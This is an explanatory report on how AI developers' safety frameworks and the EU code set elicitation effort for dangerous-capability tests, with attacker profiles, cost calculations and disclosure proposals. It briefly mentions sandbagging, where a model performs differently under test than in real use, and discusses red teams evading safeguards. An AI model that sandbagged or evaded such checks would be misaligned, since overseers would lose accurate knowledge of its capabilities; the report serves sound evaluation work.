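OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. In a passage that Zhang quotes, OpenAI aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and to adjust its tests to the access those attackers are likely to have. This rules out testing for the average attacker but doesn't specify how far above average to go. Suppose 90 of every 100 likely attackers would spend up to $1,000, nine would spend $10,000 and one $100,000. A tester could reasonably call either of the two larger sums the high end. If success rises with the budget as it does for AISI's hypothetical model, the choice between them changes the score by about 18 percentage points.

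In its February 2025 policy, Microsoft says the resources used for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors". On one reading, a tester can spend less than an attacker would and estimate what the model would do with the attacker's resources. This saves money but relies on a forecast, and forecasts over many attempts are least reliable when a model has solved almost nothing.

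In its April 2026 framework, Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities fit the release setting. It also considers what they could pay and whether they could get compute, restricted materials or a laboratory.

Anthropic has changed its policy since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the companies in December 2025. In the version in force then, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests should match what realistic attackers could do, listed some elicitation methods, and took account of widely accessible improvements made to a model after training. In the passage Zhang quotes from version 3.1, dated April 2026, Anthropic says it prefers to focus on the level of risk from its systems and on which sorts of actor to consider. The passage sets no rule for how much effort testers should put in.

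Google DeepMind's clearest statement on matching the attacker is in a research paper rather than its policy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as finding the score a model could probably reach with further improvement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". The improvement can come from fine-tuning, better prompts or more compute during a run.

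OpenAI's wording may change. In May, when it published a separate document relating its practices to Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

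### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, applies to developers of the most advanced models.

For a full risk assessment, Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires developers to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, and to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Its examples include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its scaffold, its tools and the compute it may use. Appendix 3.4 adds compute budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Together, the two appendices cover all four settings that stand in for an attacker's resources.

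Which of the code's two minimums is stricter depends on the attacker. If the scenario involves a foreign intelligence service, the developer may have to go beyond published techniques to match it. If it involves a novice who only types prompts into a chat window, the developer must still meet the state-of-the-art requirement, which goes far beyond what that person could do.

Developers must also match the scaffolds and tools that they expect their model's ordinary users to have. This helps the tests represent novice attackers too. If a company sells its model inside a capable coding agent, a novice can get that scaffold by subscribing.

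Appendix 3 of the code sets no figure for tokens, attempts or money. It leaves these to the developer, who also writes the risk scenarios that determine which attackers count. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, and that has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. Palisade Research spent a week longer than that on the InterCode hacking challenges alone.

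Quick tests during a model's development don't have to meet Appendix 3. This is reasonable if the developer uses them only to flag that the model may be dangerous, not to conclude that it is safe.

### Which attackers the policies describe

A promise to match attackers is only as precise as the description of them. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the policies that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026. The table paraphrases the descriptions from the eight developers that were clearest about the attacker.

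| Developer | Attacker using biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Attacker using hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Someone moderately skilled, for instance with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | None |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | A "determined actor" |
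| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented undergraduate-level programmer with three months and $1 million of compute |
| Meta | From small cells with low skill to well-resourced, highly skilled groups | None directly; the policy compares the model with expert teams working for a month or more |
| Microsoft | From someone with a general science education to a PhD-level expert | From a low-skilled actor to a well-resourced expert |
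| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background, experts and terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either column. Zhang also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions, even though they can't recall a model's weights once they are released.

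Most of these descriptions concern education or skill, which an evaluator can't convert into a token budget. Magic's description of a hacker is the only one that includes a sum of money. Anthropic doesn't describe a hacker, so an evaluator has no starting point in its policy for matching a hacker's resources.

OpenAI defines dangerous hacking capability mainly by the task. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. One way to reach "Critical" is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Testers can use these definitions to decide what sort of target to build, and "only a general goal" implies very little human help. But the definitions don't specify whether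 a success that costs $10,000 should count.

Zhang argues that realism is relative to a particular attacker, so a promise of realistic testing can't be checked if the attacker is only vaguely described. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had failed to match a "well-resourced" attacker if the company never stated the attacker's resources.

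### How the policies scored

The December 2025 ratings cover the same twelve developers as Zhang's survey. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored each policy against 65 criteria. One criterion is how well the company justifies its elicitation methods by reference to attackers. On this criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five developers scored zero. The top scores here are well above the overall scores, which had a maximum of 34% and a median of 18%.

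The raters assessed whether a policy contained a commitment, and they warn that this doesn't show how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. OpenAI received its 90% for explaining several elicitation strategies well, although its policy doesn't specify how much money its assumed attackers have.

The companies did much worse at accounting for changes over time. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring risks outside their own models, such as attackers' growing abilities and the falling cost of elicitation. Meta received 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Microsoft partly addresses the problem by promising to retest its models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools.

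At recent rates of progress, an attacker could still gain a lot in the six months between tests. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the same money would buy 2.2 to 3.2 times as many tokens by the next test. For AISI's hypothetical model, that would raise the success rate by about 6 to 9 percentage points, even without better scaffolds.

### The case for matching the attacker

A matched test measures what a developer needs to know to apply its policy. If a company has promised safeguards once its model gives novices meaningful help, it must find out what novices can do with the model. A result that depends on a month of expert engineering doesn't show that, unless the experts share their work. Matching also protects legitimate users. Shah and colleagues note that safeguards are often costly and can restrict beneficial uses, so a developer has a reason not to add them to stop an attacker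 who doesn't exist.

Zhang adds that evaluators should specify which attacker the test represents before they run it, just as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Evaluators then can't choose the number of attempts to suit the results, and outsiders can check whether the settings match that attacker.

But an evaluator may not be able to match some attackers, even with a good profile of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of dangerous hacking. It gives the example of a state that could fine-tune a model on its own secret database of software flaws, which no outside tester has.

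Matching one attacker is also different from matching all of them. Suppose 50 groups each have a 5% chance of finding an important improvement that the evaluator missed. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one group finds it is 92%. If that group publishes its method, the other 49 can use it too. An evaluator who matches the effort of a typical group will therefore probably underestimate what the best-equipped group can do, and later what all of them can do.

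Shah and colleagues also warn that someone may discover a better technique only after a developer has released a model, leaving it with too few safeguards. A test that matches the attacker therefore has to account for improvements that attackers are likely to find during the model's useful life, and nobody can list these in advance.

### The case for exceeding the attacker

Testers can handle this uncertainty by putting in more effort than they expect from any attacker. If the model still fails, they don't need to know exactly how much effort an attacker would make. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss used this approach for most attackers by assuming an expert with a budget in the millions.

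Shah and colleagues apply similar reasoning to testing safeguards. A real attacker may spend far longer trying to get past a safeguard than the team hired to test it. To make up for the shorter time, they suggest giving the team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

They are less enthusiastic about exceeding attackers when testing what a model can do. They point out that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is complete. They consider putting in more quality-adjusted effort than an attacker would "likely too conservative" and a poor use of resources for safety. They don't propose a figure and leave open how much effort is right.

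Elicitation has no natural stopping point, which is a good objection to any promise to find a model's "full" capability. That doesn't settle how far a tester should go, because a tester can stop for other reasons. Further improvement may cost more than the attacker could gain from success, or the capability curve may have reached a plateau, although a better scaffold might still improve results after extra tokens stop helping.

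Whether exceeding the attacker wastes effort depends on the resource. Suppose a tester runs 71 hacking challenges five times each at $10 a run, which costs $3,550. If a tenfold increase in the token budget makes each run ten times as expensive, the tests cost $35,500, a small expense for a company that spends many millions on training a model. Ten times as much engineering is harder to supply, because a five-week project would take almost a year or need a team ten times as large. Shah and colleagues' objection is therefore much stronger for scaffolds and fine-tuning than for tokens.

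#### A margin in the threshold instead

A developer can also allow for stronger attackers by acting at a lower test score. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests conservative thresholds as one way to account for secret data. For example, if a developer would normally add safeguards at a 20% success rate, and thinks secret training data could add 10 points, it could add them at 10%. This requires no extra testing, but it produces as many false alarms as an equally cautious test.

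OpenAI has a similar rule for sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than in real use. Under this rule, if testers can't find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, they should use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true performance.

Lowering the threshold for safeguards doesn't help if the token budget is too small for the model to finish the task. A developer that stopped every run of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens would record no completions, so no threshold above zero would trigger safeguards. For long tasks, at least part of the safety margin has to come from a larger token budget.

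#### When the strongest attackers can't be ruled out

Giving a model more resources in testing than the attacker would have also becomes less useful as models improve, because more of them pass. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It had already done extensive testing, and it warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to get a clear answer about the next threshold.

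In that situation, a test that covers every plausible attacker would lead to maximum restrictions on every new model. The developer would then have to decide which attackers its safeguards must stop, and a more demanding capability test couldn't settle that question.

### The case for publishing a curve

A third approach is to measure performance over a wide range of budgets and let readers choose the budget that fits the attacker they are considering. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI recommend reporting capability as a function of compute, stating the other test settings, and comparing models over the same large range of budgets. They call wide ranges costly but necessary, because a tester who stops early can't tell whether a model has nearly reached its limit or is still improving.

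A curve that shows results across a range of resource levels lets readers concerned about different attackers use the same data. It also separates measuring what a model can do from judging which attacker matters. A developer that tests its own model has an incentive to choose an attacker the model can't help much, and a published curve makes that choice visible.

Readers may also find a curve easier to use than an exact attacker profile. Suppose a policy requires safeguards at a 20% success rate. AISI's hypothetical model reaches that rate at about 14 million tokens, which would cost a little under $3 a run at AISI's average price. Readers then only have to decide whether anyone worth worrying about would spend more than $3, rather than whether a criminal would spend $50 or $5,000. Most would agree that someone would spend more than $3.

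When testers report results as a curve across levels of attacker resources, a company's safety board still has to decide whether to release the model. Unless it can restrict access for some users and not others, it has to make the same decision for everyone. The board, rather than the tester, then has to choose which attacker to base that decision on, and a board without technical advice may be worse at choosing than the tester.

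A single curve also shows the effect of only one resource. To cover differences in engineering, a tester could repeat the experiment with, say, each combination of three scaffolds and three levels of fine-tuning, producing nine curves. At $3,550 per set of runs, this would cost about $32,000, plus the labour of preparing the scaffolds and fine-tuned models. McFadyen and colleagues varied only simple settings and say their results are a lower bound on what such methods can bring out. They also caution that giving every model the same set-up makes a comparison fair but doesn't guarantee that any model has shown its full ability.

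#### Projecting past the last measurement

McFadyen and colleagues cite Cerruti (2026) for the point that a curve of success against budget shows whether success is still increasing as the budget grows. If it is, a reader can extend the curve beyond the tester's budget to estimate what a richer attacker would achieve.

A projection like this is a more practical way to represent a very rich attacker than paying for every run. But it will be too high if the success rate levels off soon after the last measurement, and too low if the task is so long that every measured run failed.

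Evaluators can reduce the second risk by looking at partial progress and related models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests tracking how performance changes within a family of models, which gives some evidence against a sudden jump in ability. If a smaller model completes 10 steps of an attack and a larger one completes 16, a developer has reason to expect the next model to get further, even though neither finished the attack. This evidence is weaker if the new model uses long runs much better than the older ones did, as AISI found with models released since late 2025.

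A curve is probably most useful alongside an attacker profile, because it shows how much the choice of attacker matters. If the curve is nearly flat over the range of plausible budgets, disagreement about the attacker's budget matters little. If it is steep, the developer should have to explain why it chose one budget over another.

### What developers disclose about their tests

An outsider can judge whether a test matched an attacker only if the developer publishes the settings. Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of models from 2025 gives details on both the number of attempts and the other settings for only three of the eight developers. In the table, "none listed" means the comparison has no such detail, although the developer may have published it elsewhere.

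| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Flexible limits in hacking tests, with no figure listed | None listed | None listed; time limits for machine-learning research |
| Attempts | 5 in long virology tasks | 12 in hacking tests | 10 to 50 in hacking tests |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in one hacking benchmark | Used where relevant, without saying in which tests | Step-by-step reasoning and reflection loops in hacking and other tests |
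| Tools | Code editor and terminal in hacking tests; tools in weapons tests | Used in hacking tests | Used in hacking tests |
| Fine-tuning | Helpful-only versions in weapons tests | Helpful-only versions, without saying in which tests | None listed |

The number of attempts is the only setting with a figure for all three models. Without a token budget, a reader can't work out what those attempts would cost or whether a model had any chance of completing a long task. The comparison also omits the engineering hours spent on the scaffolds. The use of helpful-only versions shows that testers removed refusals, but not that they trained the model in biology or hacking.

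Google DeepMind lists 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours for its tests of machine-learning research. Both add up to about 32 hours, so a reader can see that the testers divided roughly the same total time in two ways. Similar figures for hacking tests would show whether a low score came from short runs or from too few of them.

These documents are from 2025, and developers may disclose more now. But most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked in 2026 omit token budgets, as do Irregular's main results for GPT-6 Astra.

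Zhang accepts that developers can keep dangerous information from spreading by withholding some test details, although this also makes tests harder to check and compare. But disclosing a token budget or a number of attempts would hardly help an attacker. The sensitive details are the scaffold, the training data and the records of successful attacks.

A developer could give those parts to independent reviewers without publishing them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends that the developer submit a report on its elicitation process for outside review, along with transcripts of individual runs. A reviewer could then see whether an agent failed because the task was too hard or because it ran out of tokens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) as one of the company's new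 processes, and these would be a natural place to record elicitation effort. In the December 2025 ratings, no developer scored above 25% for having outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation protocols.

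## Setting limits for a stated attacker, with worked examples

To make a test represent a particular attacker, an evaluator can derive each limit from that attacker's money, time, skill and access. Some of the money goes on things other than AI, and the rest pays for runs. Skill and access determine the scaffold and any fine-tuning. After testing, the evaluator checks whether results have plateaued, extrapolates if the attacker could spend more than the evaluator did, and adds a margin for cheaper and better AI.

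### Published attacker profiles

Evaluators can use existing descriptions of attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on preventing the theft of AI models, defines five tiers of hacking operation, and RAND reprinted the definitions in 2026. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice. Zhang quotes the developer Magic's policy, which describes an undergraduate-level hacker.

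| Profile | People and skill | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, tier 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| RAND, tier 2 | One person broadly capable in security, with their own equipment | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| RAND, tier 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| RAND, tier 4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million |
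| RAND, tier 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |
| Clymer and colleagues' novice | One person with little or no relevant experience | More than two weeks | Under $30,000 |
| Magic's undergraduate | One talented computer science undergraduate | Three months | $1 million of compute |

RAND's dollar amounts aren't directly comparable with Magic's, because RAND's are total budgets for a single operation and Magic's covers only compute. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each mount more than 100 tier-4 operations a year. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, such a country could expect about five successes a year, so a profile should include the number of operations as well as the cost of one.

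The meaning of "attempt" also varies. Clymer and colleagues use the word for a novice's whole effort, which lasts more than two weeks. At $10 a run, $30,000 would pay for up to 3,000 agent runs within one such attempt.

RAND acknowledges that it simplifies attackers by placing them on a single scale, where more money always comes with more people and skill. Zhang rates money and time separately:

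- **Money:** under $1,000; $1,000 to $50,000; $50,000 to $1 million; $1 million to $10 million; and above that.
- **Time:** under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; and longer.

Zhang based the money tiers partly on what real attackers have spent. Nearly all of the forty terrorist plots in a study of Western Europe cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

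An evaluator who is unsure about an attacker can give a range of tiers, but should also write down what each tier means for the test, because evaluators could otherwise choose different tests for the same attacker. Zhang, for example, places a radicalised graduate researcher at the second level of technical skill, which means running one's own copy of a model, but also describes the researcher as having minimal experience beyond ordinary consumer chatbots. An evaluator could therefore test either an open-weight model with its refusals removed, to match the tier, or a chatbot with its safeguards on, to match the description.

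### Money for things other than AI

A hacker may need servers, false identities and a copy of the target's software. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials and somewhere to work. Zhang puts shared commercial laboratory space in the $1,000 to $50,000 tier, so a novice with $30,000 might have little left for AI after renting it.

RAND doesn't divide up the tier-2 hacker's $10,000, so the evaluator has to assume a split. If the hacker spends half on other things, $5,000 remains for the model. An evaluator with no basis for a split can assume the hacker spends it all on AI, which overstates what the hacker can do with the model. Magic's $1 million is already a compute budget, so it needs no deduction.

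A wrong guess about the length of a run matters less than a wrong guess about the number of attempts. Halving the token budget lowers the success rate of AISI's hypothetical model by about 5 percentage points, whereas halving the number of attempts nearly halves the chance of success when successes are very rare.

### Choosing the scaffold and fine-tuning

RAND's tier-2 hacker has several weeks, or about 120 hours if that means three weeks of full-time work. That is far more than the 17 hours that went into the competition agent Imperturbable but well short of the 500 that went into CAI. The evaluator could therefore start with the best public scaffold and give one security professional up to 120 hours to adapt it. RAND's definition covers security skills but not machine learning, so the evaluator could reasonably remove the model's refusals and do no further training.

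Magic's undergraduate has about 500 working hours and could plausibly learn to fine-tune a model. The test should include fine-tuning if the model is open-weight or its developer sells fine-tuning. The cost comes out of the same $1 million, so spending $200,000 on training would leave $800,000 for runs.

A test that models a novice attacker shouldn't automatically use a poor scaffold. RAND first gave its hacking challenges to people with chatbots from August 2025. Even technically trained participants found the harder ones very difficult in the eight hours they had. In 2026, Claude Code solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total. Anyone who can install Claude Code can now buy much of the skill those participants lacked.

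#### Where compute doesn't replace skill

RAND's targets were passive, so the result doesn't show that a novice could stay hidden from a security team or know what to do after setting off an alarm. An attacker also has to recognise success. Magic's undergraduate could pay for 100,000 runs at $10 each, but checking each result for one minute would take 1,667 hours, more than three times the working hours available. The money is therefore useful only if software can check the results.

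In biology, much of the missing skill is practical. Zhang cites research that identifies tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down, as a constraint on weapons programmes.

Zhang's radicalised researcher has less than $1,000 but has graduate training in microbiology, one to six months, and access to a university laboratory. This person already has much of the knowledge that a question-and-answer test measures. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and using participants with expertise instead of second-year undergraduates. For this attacker, the choice of participants and tasks matters more than the number of tokens.

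### Dividing the money into runs

The evaluator next divides the AI budget between the length of each run and the number of runs. The calculations below assume AISI's average cost of $10 for a run limited to 50 million tokens. At that price, $10,000 pays for 1,000 runs and $1 million pays for 100,000. AISI ran each cyber challenge only five times and each simulated network ten times.

The attacker may not have time for all 1,000 runs. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. If every run took that long, the attacker would have to keep about 31 going at once to finish in three weeks. That is feasible on private copies of a program, but simultaneous intrusions on one company's live network would probably attract attention. If the attacker did the runs one after another instead, only 32 would fit into three weeks.

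Detection could cut this further. Zhang cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before they were detected. That is long enough for about 21 runs of 15.4 hours, although an agent whose activity is more noticeable than a typical intruder's would have less time.

#### The hacker with $10,000

To show with 95% confidence that this hacker has no more than a 5% chance of success on a given task, an evaluator needs about 58 failed runs, and no successes, for every attempt the hacker can make. The table applies this rule to several versions of the hacker and to Magic's undergraduate.

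| Attacker | Attempts | Failed runs needed per task | Cost to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with one chance | 1 | 59 | $590 |
| Hacker making one run at a time for three weeks | 32 | 1,869 | $18,690 |
| Hacker who can retry freely and spends half the money on AI | 500 | About 29,200 | $292,000 |
| Hacker who can retry freely and spends all of it on AI | 1,000 | About 58,400 | $584,000 |
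| Magic's undergraduate, with free retries | 100,000 | About 5.84 million | $58.4 million |

The evaluator must spend about 58 times as much as the attacker on each task. For the hacker with 1,000 attempts, a set of 71 tasks would cost the evaluator over $41 million.

Ten failures cost only $100, but they say very little about a hacker with 1,000 attempts.

A success is much more informative than a failure. If one run in ten succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate starts at about 0.25%, and even at that rate the hacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The evaluator can therefore start with ten runs and move on to the expensive part of the test only if all ten fail.

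The first two rows of the table show low costs because those hackers can't spend their whole budget on $10 runs. They could spend the rest on longer runs, so the evaluator can rely on those figures only if a plateau check shows that longer runs wouldn't help.

#### The undergraduate with $1 million of compute

In its policy, Magic is concerned about a model that would give this attacker a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. It's hard to call 5% a substantial chance, but even if the phrase means 50%, the evaluator would need about 432,000 failed runs, which would cost $4.3 million per task.

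These totals apply only if the undergraduate can retry freely. The operator of a power station would probably notice long before the hundred-thousandth attack. But the undergraduate could use most of the runs to search a copy of the station's control software for flaws, and attack the station only after finding one that could be exploited. An evaluator could represent this plan with two tests, one allowing many attempts to find a flaw and the other a single attempt at the intrusion.

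### Cheaper evidence

Evaluators who can't pay for tens of thousands of failed runs have several cheaper options.

#### Fewer and longer runs

An evaluator could make 20 runs with a limit of 500 million tokens each. If the price rises in proportion to the limit, each run costs $100 and the set costs $2,000. This suits a long task and also gives a capability curve over a range ten times as wide.

Ruling out success directly costs just as much with longer runs. The hacker could afford 100 runs at $100 each, so the evaluator would need about 5,840 failures, which would again cost $584,000. Twenty failures show only that the success rate per run is probably below 14%.

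#### Credit for partial progress

Splitting an attack into stages can reduce the cost enormously. To limit the hacker to a 5% chance over 1,000 attempts, the evaluator has to show that a single run succeeds no more than about 0.005% of the time. Suppose the attack has three stages, and the evaluator can start the agent at the beginning of each one. If the agent succeeds at each stage no more than 3.7% of the time, its chance of completing all three in one run is at most:

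0.037 × 0.037 × 0.037 ≈ 0.00005, or 0.005%

Showing this with 95% confidence overall takes 109 failed runs at each stage. The total is 327 runs, or $3,270 at $10 each, compared with $584,000 for testing the whole attack.

This works only if the model fails at every stage. If it always completes the first two, the evaluator still needs 58,400 failures at the third. The agent must also start each stage with everything it would have gained from the earlier ones, such as passwords and notes about the network.

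A more serious problem is that attackers may be able to keep their progress. At a 3.7% success rate, each stage takes 27 tries on average, so someone who could save their position after each stage would need about 81 tries, costing $810. RAND saw one AI model use progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved time and money. Multiplying the stages' success rates understates the risk for any target where an intruder can return to an earlier foothold.

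#### Extrapolated curves

When a model has some successes, an evaluator can extend its capability curve to the attacker's budget. For example, the success rate of AISI's hypothetical model would rise from 30% to about 48% with ten times the token budget if its trend continued. That increase matters to an attacker with one chance, but 30% is already more than enough for one who can retry freely.

AISI is developing methods to predict performance at high budgets from lower-budget runs, but still treats it as an open question whether this can be done. If every lower-budget run has failed, there is no trend from which to predict performance at higher budgets.

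#### Treating the capability as present

A developer can also assume that the model can do the task, instead of trying to prove that it can't. Clymer and colleagues describe how the developer would then have to test its safeguards. A red team, a group paid to get around the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The red team should be at least as well resourced as the novices it represents, and more competent on average.

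Clymer and colleagues then replace the single attacker with a population. They combine two estimates: how the chance of success grows with the time a novice spends, and how long different novices would persist. Suppose there are 100 novices, of whom 90 would give up after three weeks and ten would continue for six months. Without safeguards, the model gives them a 1% chance after three weeks and a 10% chance after six months:

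expected successes = 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.9

If the safeguards take two months to evade, the 90 give up before getting any help. The other ten have four months left, which might give each a 7% chance of success, or 0.7 expected successes in total. If the same people would have had 0.5 expected successes without the model, the safeguards reduce the model's contribution from 1.4 to 0.2. All these numbers are invented. A real developer would need experts to estimate how many people would persist, which is probably the least certain part of the calculation.

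For the undergraduate with $1 million, it is usually sensible to assume the model has the capability unless it fails badly at several separate stages. For the hacker with $10,000, spending a few thousand dollars on longer runs and staged tests could provide useful evidence before the developer makes that assumption. But the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues consider, such as account bans and filters, require the developer to control access. For an open-weight model, assuming a dangerous capability is present may mean not releasing the weights.

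### Adding a margin

Even a test that closely matches its stated attacker goes out of date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends regularly updating descriptions of attackers, including how they use AI in practice. The evaluator also needs a margin to allow for changes between updates.

The size of the margin should depend on how long the developer would take to respond to a new danger. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the risk forecast for one month ahead below the acceptable level, because their hypothetical developer can fix its safeguards within a month. They describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's real reaction time. The table shows the margin for falling prices alone, assuming they fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

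| Time the test has to cover | Multiply the attacker's AI budget by | What $10,000 becomes, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.14 to 1.21 | $11,400 to $12,100 |
| Six months | 2.2 to 3.2 | $22,000 to $32,000 |
| One year | 5 to 10 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Three years | 125 to 1,000 | $1.25 million to $10 million |

The last row is the most relevant to open-weight models, since a developer can't withdraw them. If prices kept falling at these rates, RAND's lone hacker would have more buying power in three years than Magic's undergraduate has today. A developer that plans to release weights should therefore test against a much richer attacker than the one it worries about now. The trend may not hold steady for three years, though, so the exact multiplier is unreliable.

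Better tools require a separate allowance. If a new scaffold doubled a low success rate, it would help the attacker about as much as doubling the number of attempts. The two allowances multiply, so a 3.2-fold price allowance and a doubled success rate make 1,000 attempts equivalent to about 6,300. But the doubling is only an assumption, and no multiplier covers a tool that lets the model do something it previously couldn't. Evaluators can account for such a tool only by retesting when it appears.

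Applying this margin to the count of failed runs would raise the cost of testing for the $10,000 hacker from $584,000 to about $3.7 million. It is far cheaper to apply the price margin to a capability curve, by reading the score at 3.2 times the attacker's present budget per run.

### Reporting the limits

The evaluator should publish every limit and the assumptions behind it. The table gives an example for RAND's tier-2 hacker. Its entries don't come from a real test.

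| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker profile | One professional hacker, three weeks, $10,000 in total |
| Money reserved for other costs | Half, by assumption, leaving $5,000 for AI |
| Model version | Refusals removed, no further fine-tuning |
| Scaffold | Best public agent, plus 120 hours of work by one security professional on separate practice tasks |
| Limits on each run | 50 million tokens, 24 hours, automatic summaries when the context fills |
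| Submissions | Unlimited, with correctness feedback |
| Hints and human help | None |
| Target | Simulated network with automated defences but no security team |
| Number of runs | Ten per task, with the number of successes for each task |
| Cost | $10 per run on average, with the token count, prices and date |
| Plateau check | Score at half the token budget and at the full budget |
| Attempts assumed for the attacker | 500 with free retries; one against a live target |
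| Forecasts | Range for 500 attempts, labelled as a forecast |
| Margin and expiry | 3.2 times the AI budget; retest within six months |

A reader who disagrees with an entry can change it and recalculate. For example, someone who thinks the hacker would spend $9,000 on AI would allow 900 attempts instead of 500.

Zhang proposes that developers publish their attacker profiles in their safety policies and explain in each model's system card how the tests addressed every attribute in the profile. An independent body would record the profiles in a public register before the results are known, with dangerous details removed, and would compare the policies with the system cards. He models these checks on audits under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Such an audit could catch a company that promised to test for a $10,000 attacker and then allowed only $100 of runs. Checking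 whether $10,000 was the right amount would require evidence about real attackers, which an auditor couldn't get from the company's documents.
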